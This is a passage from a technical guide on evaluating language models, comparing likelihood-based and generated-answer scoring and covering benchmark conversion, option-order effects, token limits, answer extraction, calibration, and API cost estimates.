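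Pasternak argues that models seldom write emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are improbable for a reason unrelated to meaning. To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more when measured by probability than by forced choice, as this explanation predicts. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and prompts to understanding it, and treats the two methods as complementary. On that view, a prompted grammar test is legitimate, but an evaluator still can't report its result as a BLiMP score.

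### How the gap grows with model size

The largest comparison of the two approaches covers more than grammar. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 open-weight models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 questions from 10 multiple-choice datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

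For the likelihood test, another model turned each answer option into a statement. For a question about what clouds form, the option "rain" might become "The type of water formation formed by clouds is rain". Each tested model then processed every statement without the question or the other options. Bondielli and colleagues counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. For the prompted test, each tested model was given the question with all its options and had to reply with a letter.

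Accuracy measured by statement likelihood rose slowly with model size and stayed within a narrow range. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, barely changed this accuracy. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often scored much worse when prompted than by statement likelihood, while large models scored far better when prompted. Instruction-tuned models began scoring higher when prompted at smaller sizes than base models did.

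As a control, Bondielli and colleagues also ran ordinary likelihood-scored multiple choice on 51 of the models. In this format, the model sees the question and all the options before the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answers. These scores rose with size much as the prompted scores did, and the difference between the slopes was not significant ($p = 0.58$). Likelihood scoring by itself therefore does not explain the flat curve. How scores change with size appears to depend on whether the model sees the question and the choices.

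The control covers only about half the models, and a non-significant difference does not prove that the slopes are equal. The two sets of scores were also only moderately correlated (0.54), so a model's likelihood score predicts its prompted score poorly, even if both tend to rise with size.

The statement test has its own weaknesses. Like any per-token average, perplexity depends partly on the tokenizer and on answer length. A model's top two statements usually had almost equal perplexities, so small differences in wording could decide the result. Bondielli and colleagues did have two AI judges check the statements in a sample of 900 items. The judges found that 99% kept their meaning, and one found that 95% of items used the same template for every option. The researchers say they excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but their list includes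 two versions of one, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These results suggest that conversion will not affect all the benchmarks in the middle group equally. Likelihood-scored MMLU already includes the answer options in the prompt, as the control did, so its scores should rise with model size in much the same way after conversion as before. HellaSwag normally leaves them out, so conversion may help large models more than small ones. This is an inference, because Bondielli and colleagues tested neither benchmark.

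### Comparing a large closed model with a small open one

If an evaluator scores a leading closed model and an open-weight model of 3 billion parameters on the answers they write, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the smaller model's trouble with instructions and answer formats. That is fair if the evaluator wants to know which model to use for answering questions, but it probably overstates how much more the closed model knows. Michaelov and colleagues make this objection to prompted grammar tests in particular.

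Scoring the small model by likelihood and the large one by its written answers doesn't fix this, because it mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the scoring method, as the CompMath-MCQ comparison did. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) mixed the two in the same way. It tested whether models given the background to 1,323 scientific papers could pick out each paper's actual hypothesis from 16 candidates. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, scored by average log-likelihood, ranked the right one first 33.1% of the time. GPT-5, which had to list its top five in reply to a single prompt, ranked it first about half as often, 16.6% of the time.

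Rajwal and colleagues conclude that likelihood is the stronger signal, but they did not give the open-weight models GPT-5's prompt, so their design cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. They acknowledge that the correct hypotheses, which experts wrote, may simply be more fluent than the alternatives, and fluent text tends to receive a higher likelihood. They also gave GPT-5 confusing instructions to rank all 16 candidates but return only five.

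A second figure in the study is misleading. GPT-5 placed the correct hypothesis above a competing one in 37.4% of pairs, which is better than chance, although Rajwal and colleagues describe it as worse than random ordering. They put the correct hypothesis last whenever GPT-5 left it out of its top five, and under that rule a model that listed five candidates at random would score about 27%, not 50%.

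A sounder plan is to score both models on generated answers and include at least one large open-weight model. The evaluator can then apply dual scoring to the open-weight models to measure how much the scoring method changes their results. The evaluator shouldn't use that difference to correct the closed model's score, because it varies with model size and Bondielli and colleagues excluded reasoning models.

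### Substitutes for token-level confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Evaluators often use the probability of the answer tokens as the confidence. When a model returns only text, the two main substitutes are asking it how confident it is and asking the question several times to see how often the answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that this requires about one run for stated confidence and $k$ runs for agreement across $k$ samples.

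In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues measured the stated confidence of 15 closed models on 200 private four-option questions. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0% to 100% that it was right. The models were ranked by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence.

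That baseline is a poor test of calibration because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% confidence is calibrated overall but scores about 0.21, worse than the random guesser. A better check is whether a model scores below $a(1-a)$, the score it would get by stating its average accuracy $a$ every time. The last column below applies this check to the published accuracies.

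| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was informative even though the model missed the random baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was about as useful as a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was much less useful than a constant. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their prompt may also have affected these numbers. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and Flash-Lite's answers clustered near 25 or between 80 and 100.

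Stated confidence is especially weak for comparing models of different sizes. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The usefulness of stated confidence can also vary between tests of the same model. When *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added Claude's stated confidence to another confidence measure, the area under the curve for separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.006 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

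With an open-weight model, researchers can measure how much information the model's stated confidence leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that makes forecasts. Forecasts the model made with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. A probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal values, had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can build such a probe for it.

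Agreement across repeats is closer to the missing probability. If 8 of 10 replies choose C, the estimate for C is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.13. As *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out, this scores the question rather than one chain of reasoning, and it takes about ten times as much computation. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked correctness closely across many models and datasets, while stated confidence was a weak signal for reasoning models.

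Agreement among repeated replies measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings, since a lower temperature makes replies agree more. If two providers fix different settings, a difference in agreement may come from the settings rather than the models.

### Whether closed models are suitable for comparison at all

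Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for research that evaluates or compares models. One of their reasons is that researchers who see only a model's text cannot directly measure its confidence or compare the probabilities it assigns to unlikely texts. Grading the text is also unreliable, because many different replies can be correct, and exact matching, automatic similarity scores, AI judges and human graders all make systematic errors.

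Someone choosing a model to write code or answer customers' questions sees its generated text, not its log-likelihoods, so a test of its written answers is closer to what they need. Michaelov and colleagues accept part of this argument, allowing closed models in studies of how deployed systems affect people and as proof that some system can do a task.

Their objection about restricted information is also narrower than their overall verdict. They say text is not enough when a researcher wants to go beyond simple measures such as top-answer accuracy, but most comparisons of closed models report accuracy on generated answers. Grading errors are a real problem, but they also affect open-weight models when evaluators mark their written answers. Their summary lists two other obstacles to comparing models: providers change their models, and a score belongs to the whole product, including hidden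 instructions and filters. Someone choosing between products may want that whole-product score, though changes to the model remain a problem.

For comparisons of written answers, then, the reply is the stronger argument. But evaluations that measure a model's grammar or associations through its probabilities still can't be run without them. The reply also doesn't account for outputs that are too rare for an evaluator to see but common enough to reach users. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million, a test with 10,000 generations has about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. A service that answers a billion similar requests a day would produce it about a thousand times a day.

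## Turning multiple-choice tasks into generated answers

A multiple-choice benchmark designed for likelihood scoring can run on a text-only model if the prompt lists the options and asks the model to choose one. Tests with no answer to choose, such as perplexity, cannot be converted this way. The conversion has seven steps:

1. List the options with labels.
2. Fix the instruction and the answer format.
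3. Vary the order of the options.
4. Set a generation limit that almost no reply reaches.
5. Extract the answer from each reply.
6. Decide how to count refusals and unreadable replies.
7. Check a sample by hand.

A mistake at any step can change a score by more than the difference between a weak model and a strong one. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions, changing one setting at a time where they could. Changing one setting sometimes moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

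### How one study converted TruthfulQA

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models scored too well on TruthfulQA because its questions were public. They wrote new questions of the same kind and tested 20 models on both sets. TruthfulQA's original scoring needed log-likelihoods, which OpenAI and other providers had stopped supplying. They also objected that likelihood scoring penalises long answers and leaves out unlisted answers that the model might be more likely to give.

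Their prompt listed the options in alphabetical order, without labels, and told the model to repeat one of them exactly. Their software kept only the first line of the reply, because some models went on to write more questions, and looked for an exact match. If it found none, it sent a second prompt that numbered the options and asked for a number, and if that failed, a third that asked for a letter. It then moved every option along by one place and started again. It collected at least five answers per question and stopped when one option had been chosen three more times than any other. After 100 attempts without a clear winner, it took the option chosen most often.

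Haimes and colleagues used this procedure for open-weight and closed models alike, so their scores are comparable in a way that many later ones are not. Two details are less worth copying. The fallback prompts mean that a model that follows instructions poorly ends up taking a different test. The three-choice lead also rewards a model for its favourite answer, which can differ a lot from its accuracy on a single reply. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time and the same wrong option 40% of the time. Ignoring the five-answer minimum, the right option gets three ahead first with probability

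$$\frac{1}{1+(0.4/0.6)^3} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who asks the model once still gets the right answer only 60% of the time.

### Writing the prompt

A simpler conversion uses one prompt for every model:

```
{question}

A. {first option}
B. {second option}
C. {third option}
D. {fourth option}

Exactly one option is correct. Always choose one, even if you are unsure.
You may reason first. The last line of your reply must be the word
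"Answer", a colon and the letter of the option you choose.
```

Letters are safer than numbers as labels because the options themselves may be numbers. The prompt describes the last line in words because a placeholder can keep some models from giving a valid answer. CyberMetric, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, ends its prompt with the pattern "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a small cybersecurity model, returned nothing on 490 questions and scored 1.0%. The median score of the unaffected models was 91.9%. All four affected models gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

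The instruction also has to match the wording of the questions. SecEval's instruction is to "select the correct answers", but some of its questions are worded as if they have only one. On 927 questions with several correct answers, eight models each gave a single letter 10.1% to 33.0% of the time. These answers were marked wrong because the benchmark gives no partial credit.

Whether a model may reason before it answers is also part of the test. A prompt that allows only a letter stops an ordinary open-weight model from working through the problem, while a closed reasoning model still does so in hidden reasoning. Letting every model reason visibly reduces this difference but does not remove it.

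### Varying the order of the options

The order of the answer options has no effect when the evaluator scores the full text of each one separately, but it can matter when the prompt lists them together. A benchmark's file may list the options in an unusable order. For example, TruthfulQA's MC1 data puts the correct answer first in every item, so an evaluator who kept that order would make A the right answer to every question.

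Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured the effect on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once per rotation of its options (ABCD, then DABC, and so on), so that every option appeared once under every letter. An item "flips" if the content of the model's choice changes between rotations. If a model replies A every time, the item flips, because A labels a different option in each rotation.

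The flip rate limits how much order can matter: accuracy under any two rotations differs by at most the share of items that flip. Accuracy in turn limits the flip rate. Every item that flips includes at least one wrong answer, so with $K$ options and average accuracy $A$,

$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1-A).$$

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. In practice, accurate models flipped much less often than inaccurate ones, and the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95.

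Counting how often a model picks each letter is a common check for order effects, but it can fail to show how large they are. Ok and colleagues proved that under full rotation, the standard deviation of the letters' shares equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers on the items that flip. A model that flips on 40% of items with an unevenness of 0.05 therefore has the same standard deviation, 0.02, as a model that flips on 5% with an unevenness of 0.4, even though the first model's answers depend on order eight times as often.

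Strong closed models seem fairly insensitive to the order of the answer options. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of items for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. Roughly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Some of the small models' changes were probably chance variation between replies, and shuffling alone cannot separate that from an effect of order.

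There are exceptions. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, found that Grok 4's score on one small dataset varied more when the order changed than when the test was rerun in the same order. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), three models' accuracies ranged from 55% to 82% in the original order but only from about 70% to 76% after shuffling.

Asking every question in all four rotations takes four times as many calls. A cheaper design gives each item one rotation, chosen so that the correct answer falls equally often under each letter, and keeps that rotation for every model. The evaluator can then run all four rotations on perhaps 100 items to estimate each model's flip rate. Before rotating, the evaluator needs to check options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B", because moving them can make them wrong.

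### Setting the generation limit

The generation limit is the largest number of tokens the model may produce in one reply. A model that reaches it stops mid-sentence, often before it has given an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only this limit while testing Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems:

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
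|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

GSM8K answers are numbers rather than letters, but a model that reasons before answering a multiple-choice question fails in the same way. Without the second column, the score at 256 tokens could be mistaken for a mediocre model's.

Raising the limit further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven of the 1,319 answers and increased the average reply from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens. A generous limit therefore adds little to the average length of a reply, although a few replies may run very long.

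Reasoning models need a much higher token limit because their reasoning usually counts towards it. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and scored 8.4%. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), raising the limit to 24,287 tokens reduced Phi-4-reasoning-plus's share of incomplete replies on one task from 95.7% to 8.1%, which is still too high for a clean comparison.

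A token limit can be unfair even when it is the same for every model. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of text formatting, limited every model to 7,168 tokens per reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit on 12% to 13% of replies, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts and sometimes repeated one character until it ran out of tokens.

Verma advises setting the token limit on a separate group of questions, raising it until almost no reply reaches it and accuracy stops improving. The API's stop reason shows which replies ran out of tokens. The evaluator should set the limit separately for each model and reasoning setting.

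Two related settings can also cut off answers:

- **Stop sequences.** RedSage-Bench, another of the audited benchmarks, ends generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break at the start of its reasoning, so it returned nothing and scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% when Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence and let it finish.
- **Minimum limits.** SecEval allows five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed. The benchmark's software saved the error messages as replies, found a few letters from A to D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

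### Extracting the answer

Verma also saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K and scored the identical text with three extraction rules:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a `####` marker | 87.87% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign; otherwise take the last number | 54.59% |

The third rule often extracted a number from the middle of the working, which lowered the model's score by 36 points, even though the rule looks the most careful of the three.

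Extraction rules can also distort a comparison, because models differ in how closely they follow the format. Berriche and colleagues applied two of RedSage-Bench's rules to the same replies. One requires the whole reply to match the answer, and the other requires only the beginning of the reply to match. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both. Llama-3.3 scored 61.3% under the stricter rule and 85.8% under the looser one, which cut GPT-5.4's lead over it from 29.4 points to 4.9. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters, went from 0.3% to 80.0% because it gave the right letter and then kept writing.

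Looser rules can also fail. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before discussing them, so a rule that took the first option letter in the reply recorded A as its answer.

A sensible order is to remove any visible reasoning block, then look for the required "Answer:" line and take the last one if there are several. For replies without such a line, the software for *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) has a useful restriction. It accepts a letter in bold or brackets only if the reply contains exactly one match. Most replies should not need this fallback, since in *ABCD* (2026) the first rule alone was enough for more than 95% of replies from most models.

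A second language model can extract answers from the remaining replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sends each question and reply to GPT-4o mini, which returns a letter, and uses text patterns as a backup. Such patterns easily go wrong. The first one, as printed, takes any letter that follows "answer" and a space, so it returns "i" for "The answer is C" unless other code rejects letters that are not options. A language model used for extraction also needs the option to return "none", because otherwise it may answer the question itself when the reply contains no answer.

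The evaluator should apply the same rules to every model and record which rule produced each answer, because a lenient rule may matter for only one model. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, one such rule raised Kimi-VL's score from 6.5 to 33.1 and changed no other model's score by more than a point.

### Counting refusals and unreadable replies

Suppose a model gets $c$ answers right out of $n$ questions, and the software can read an answer in $v$ of its replies. Some benchmarks report $c/v$, which leaves out the unreadable replies, and others report $c/n$, which counts them as wrong. On one task in the audit, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both were right. Its accuracy was 100.0% by the first formula and 0.2% by the second.

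Neither number is very informative about Gemma-4, but $c/n$ is the better default because a model can't raise it by failing to answer hard questions. The evaluator should publish the share of unreadable replies beside it. The range from $c/n$ to $(c+n-v)/n$ shows how much those replies could change the score. With 780 right answers and 40 unreadable replies out of 1,000, the range is 78.0% to 82.0%. If another model scores 80% with no unreadable replies, the evaluator needs to fix the format or the limit before ranking the two.

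Incomplete replies should be treated the same way. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 with medium reasoning ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of replies to a binary addition task, depending on the input format. Excluding those replies instead of counting them as wrong would have raised accuracy by up to 0.58 (on a 0-to-1 scale) for some number lengths. *Seeking in Space* leaves a result out of the ranking if more than 15% of the replies behind it were incomplete, but comparing models a few points apart requires a much lower threshold.

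Some evaluators assign a random option when they find no answer, as *ABCD* does. With four options, this turns 40 unreadable replies into about 10 right answers, which adds about one percentage point to the score on a 1,000-question test. It also makes generated scores a little more like likelihood scores, because likelihood scoring always produces a choice, even for a question the model would refuse to answer. But random assignment hides refusals, which are failures for someone choosing a model to use.

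Telling the model that it may decline changes the test. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 models, giving 1 point for a right answer, deducting $1/(K-1)$ points for a wrong one, and giving 0 for declining, so random guessing scored 0 on average. GPT-5 models rarely declined, while Command-R+ often did. Under ordinary accuracy, permission to decline would have lowered Command-R+'s score, which is why the prompt above tells the model always to choose.

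A failed request is different from a refusal. The evaluator should resend a failed request and should never pass an error message to the extraction software.

### Checking a sample by hand

The last step is to read some replies and compare the recorded answers with what the model wrote. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a person marked 100 replies per dataset from each of three models, 1,200 in all, and the team compared those marks with the results from text patterns and an AI judge. The paper reports correlations, but counts of right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right would be more useful, since they show which models the scoring rule hurts.

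One hundred random replies per model is a reasonable start. If the reader finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The unreadable replies need a separate sample because a random one will contain few of them. All this is worth doing on a pilot run before paying for the full one.

### Tables that mix the two methods

Evaluators sometimes convert a benchmark for the closed models only. For example, on CompMath-MCQ, the graduate mathematics test described earlier, Raimondi and colleagues scored the five open-weight models by likelihood and the three closed ones by their generated answers. The closed models' prompt listed all the options, so those models could compare them and eliminate some, but they lost points for any reply in the wrong format.

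Raimondi and colleagues prefer likelihood scoring because it needs no answer extraction and gives the same result every time. They also argue that it makes the order and wording of the options matter less.

The first two reasons are sound, and there is some evidence that likelihood scores are steadier in general. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, 2025) scored Llama 3.1 8B both ways on MMLU questions while changing a description of a person in the prompt, such as "You are a female". The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.013 by likelihood and 0.020 by generation. The third reason holds only if the prompt doesn't list the options. In their main experiments, Ok and colleagues picked each answer by comparing the probabilities of the letters, which is also likelihood scoring, and the order of the options still changed models' choices.

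These reasons support scoring every model by likelihood, but they don't justify putting likelihood scores and generated-answer scores in one table when the closed models don't provide likelihoods.

Such a table still supports comparisons within each group. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.4% by the same method, so Qwen3-Coder did better on this test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both scored by the other method, but their scores of 90.6% and 90.9% are too close to rank with 1,500 questions. A single model's scores can also be compared across topics, such as Claude's 99.0% on Python and 80.7% on vector calculus. The table cannot support the claim by Raimondi and colleagues that specialised open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones, because every measurement of that gap compares scores from different methods.

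### Dual scoring

The remedy, as in the previous section, is to compare all the models on generated answers and also score the open-weight ones by likelihood on the same items (dual scoring). The likelihood scores also connect the new results to older ones. Berriche and colleagues scored eight open-weight models both ways on RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 questions, and on MMLU's 100 computer security questions. They had to leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the APIs gave no logprobs. The shift below is the generated score minus the likelihood score, in percentage points.

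| Model | RedSage: likelihood | RedSage: generated | Shift | MMLU security: likelihood | MMLU security: generated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | −40.9 | 66.0% | 59.0% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | +26.7 | 80.0% | 57.0% | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | +0.3 | 82.0% | 78.0% | −4.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | −1.2 | 49.0% | 36.0% | −13.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1% | 85.9% | +1.8 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.0 |
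| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 79.0% | +5.2 | 83.0% | 66.0% | −17.0 |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4% | 78.2% | +3.8 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | +1.1 | 85.0% | 81.0% | −4.0 |

On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 beats Qwen3.6 by 27 points under one method and loses by 40 under the other, so a table that mixed the two methods could have shown either model far ahead.

A large shift often means that one of the two set-ups is broken. Berriche and colleagues later reran the generated-answer tests with standard prompts, enough tokens and an AI judge to extract the answers. On the MMLU questions, GPT-OSS rose from 36.0% to 86.0% and Gemma-4 from 59.0% to 90.0%, which changed Gemma-4's shift on that test from −7 to +24 points. On RedSage-Bench, no model scored below 75.1% in the new set-up, so most of Gemma-4's 40.9-point loss came from how the benchmark had collected and read its answers.

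The likelihood side can break as well. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated answer, chat format, no worked examples | 77.20% |
| Generated answer, chat format, five worked examples | 75.20% |
| Likelihood of the options, plain text prompt, five worked examples | 75.80% |
| Likelihood of the letters as the first token of a chat reply | 21.10% |

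The first three results are within two points of one another. The last is below the 25% expected from guessing, because the method assumes the reply starts with the answer letter, which the chat format did not ensure. Verma also compared this last method with generated answers on two other models. The gap was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

To find the cause of a shift, the evaluator can sort the items by which method got them right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, 60 are right only by likelihood and 20 only by generation, so the score shifts by −4 points. If 45 of the 60 have unreadable replies, the problem is mostly the answer format, which the evaluator can fix. If all 60 have clear but wrong answers, the model gives different answers when it generates them. Bondielli and colleagues concluded from their 95 models that evaluators should not treat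 the two kinds of test as interchangeable, even when both work as intended.

The average shift among open-weight models is not a reliable correction for a closed model's score. If open-weight models lose four points on average when they generate their answers, adding four points to a closed model's score to compare it with published likelihood scores assumes that the closed model would shift by about the same amount. The eight shifts on RedSage-Bench average only −0.4 points, but their standard deviation is 18.6, so the average is almost no help in predicting the next model's shift. Even a model's own shift may not carry over to another benchmark. Qwen3.6 gained 26.7 points from generation on one benchmark and lost 23.0 on the other. Verma makes the same point about the three gaps on MMLU, calling the gap an interaction between the model and the scoring method, "not a constant to subtract".

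The fix for CompMath-MCQ would be to give the five open-weight models the same numbered prompt as the closed ones and rank all eight on the results. The existing likelihood scores could stay in a second column, left blank for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

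## Estimating the cost and deciding on long-context tasks

Once the tasks are converted, the evaluator can estimate what the full run will cost. Providers charge one price for input tokens (the prompt) and a higher one for output tokens (the reply and any reasoning before it). For $n$ items, $r$ repeats and $t$ prompt templates, the cost of testing one model is

$$C = n\,r\,t\,(I\,p_I + O\,p_O + J),$$

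where $I$ and $O$ are the average input and output tokens per call, $p_I$ and $p_O$ are the prices per token, and $J$ is the average cost of having another model judge one reply. If a fixed rule marks the answers, $J$ is zero.

### Getting the token counts from a pilot

Providers publish their prices, but the evaluator has to measure the token counts. A pilot of 20 to 50 random items from each task, run with the same settings as the full run, is usually enough. Each API reply normally includes the number of tokens used. The evaluator should use those figures instead of measuring the visible text, because providers bill hidden reasoning as output, and a one-letter reply can use 2,000 output tokens.

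The cost estimate should use the mean reply length rather than the median, because a few very long replies can make up much of the bill. For the same reason, the mean from a small pilot can be far from the true mean. Suppose 30 pilot replies average 2,000 output tokens with a standard deviation of 2,400. The standard error is $2{,}400/\sqrt{30} \approx 440$ tokens, so the true mean could plausibly be between about 1,100 and 2,900. The generation limit sets an upper bound, since the output of each reply can cost at most the limit times the output price.

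Each model needs its own pilot because tokenizers split the same text differently. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages and found that Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model. At that ratio, a model priced at $4 per million tokens costs as much for the same text as a typical model priced at $6. Cost also varies by language. Across all the models, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English.

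Long-context benchmarks also differ in which tokenizer they use to measure input length. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used each model's own tokenizer, so two models tested at "128K" may have received different amounts of text. Using one tokenizer for every input is better for a comparison because all the models receive the same text, even if the bills differ.

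In a task with several turns, each call normally includes the whole conversation so far, so the total input cost grows faster than the conversation. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the calls use 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 input tokens.

A pilot can also show that a model isn't worth running. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared cheap "decision models", which choose among fixed answers without writing text, as judges of other models' replies. Subramanian made 100 pilot calls to each of 30 candidates, projected the cost of the full suite (about 38,000 requests per model) and dropped any model projected to cost more than $4. The pilot also showed that one model returned server errors on 40% of calls.

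### A worked bill

Subramanian lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table uses those prices to estimate the cost of a short task with 400 input tokens per item and a long one with 512,000. Both estimates assume 2,000 output tokens per reply, one template, one repeat and no judge.

| Run | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, 500 items | $0.80 | $20.00 | $20.80 |
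| Long task, 1 item | $2.05 | $0.04 | $2.09 |
| Long task, 50 items | $102.40 | $2.00 | $104.40 |
| Long task, 300 items | $614.40 | $12.00 | $626.40 |
| Twelve long tasks, 50 items each | $1,228.80 | $24.00 | $1,252.80 |
| Twelve long tasks, 300 items each | $7,372.80 | $144.00 | $7,516.80 |

Output tokens make up 96% of the short task's cost, and input tokens make up 98% of the long task's cost. Doubling the length of the model's reasoning nearly doubles the short task's cost, to $40.80, but raises the long task's cost by only 2%. Lowering reasoning effort can therefore save money on short tasks, though it changes what the test measures. On long tasks, the only large savings come from sending fewer input tokens or paying less for them.

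With three templates and four repeats, the 50 long items cost $1,252.80, as much as running twelve such datasets once.

A judge adds little to the cost if it needs to read only the reply and a reference answer. In Subramanian's test, Opus 5.5 cost $0.1308 to score 16 replies to one prompt, or less than a cent per reply. A decision model called Jev, given a reference answer that GPT-5.6 wrote once per prompt, scored all 16 for $0.0051. It ranked a correct reply first on 90.8% of prompts, compared with 94.6% for Opus. But if the judge has to read the 512,000-token document to check an answer, and is priced the same as the model being tested, it roughly doubles the cost. On long inputs, even the best decision models were 10 to 12 points less accurate than GPT-5.6.

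Time can also be a limit. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an evaluation system tested with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on an account limited to 10,000 requests and 2 million tokens a minute. That allows thousands of calls a minute with short prompts but fewer than four with 512,000-token prompts, so 3,600 of these long calls would take more than 15 hours.

### What studies have cut

The worked example is based on *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which built twelve long-context datasets and ran 30 models on them. It used 50 samples per dataset for the closed models "due to cost" and 300 for all the others. Its main charts show the closed models at 512K tokens and the open-weight models at 128K.

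Yen and colleagues measured length with the Llama 3 tokenizer, and note that 512K of its tokens often become more than 600,000 with closed models' tokenizers. At 600,000 tokens per item, running the twelve datasets would cost $1,464 with 50 items each and $8,784 with 300. Yen and colleagues also kept the correct answers short, almost always under 100 tokens, to reduce costs. This saves very little at 512K, because nearly all the cost is for input tokens.

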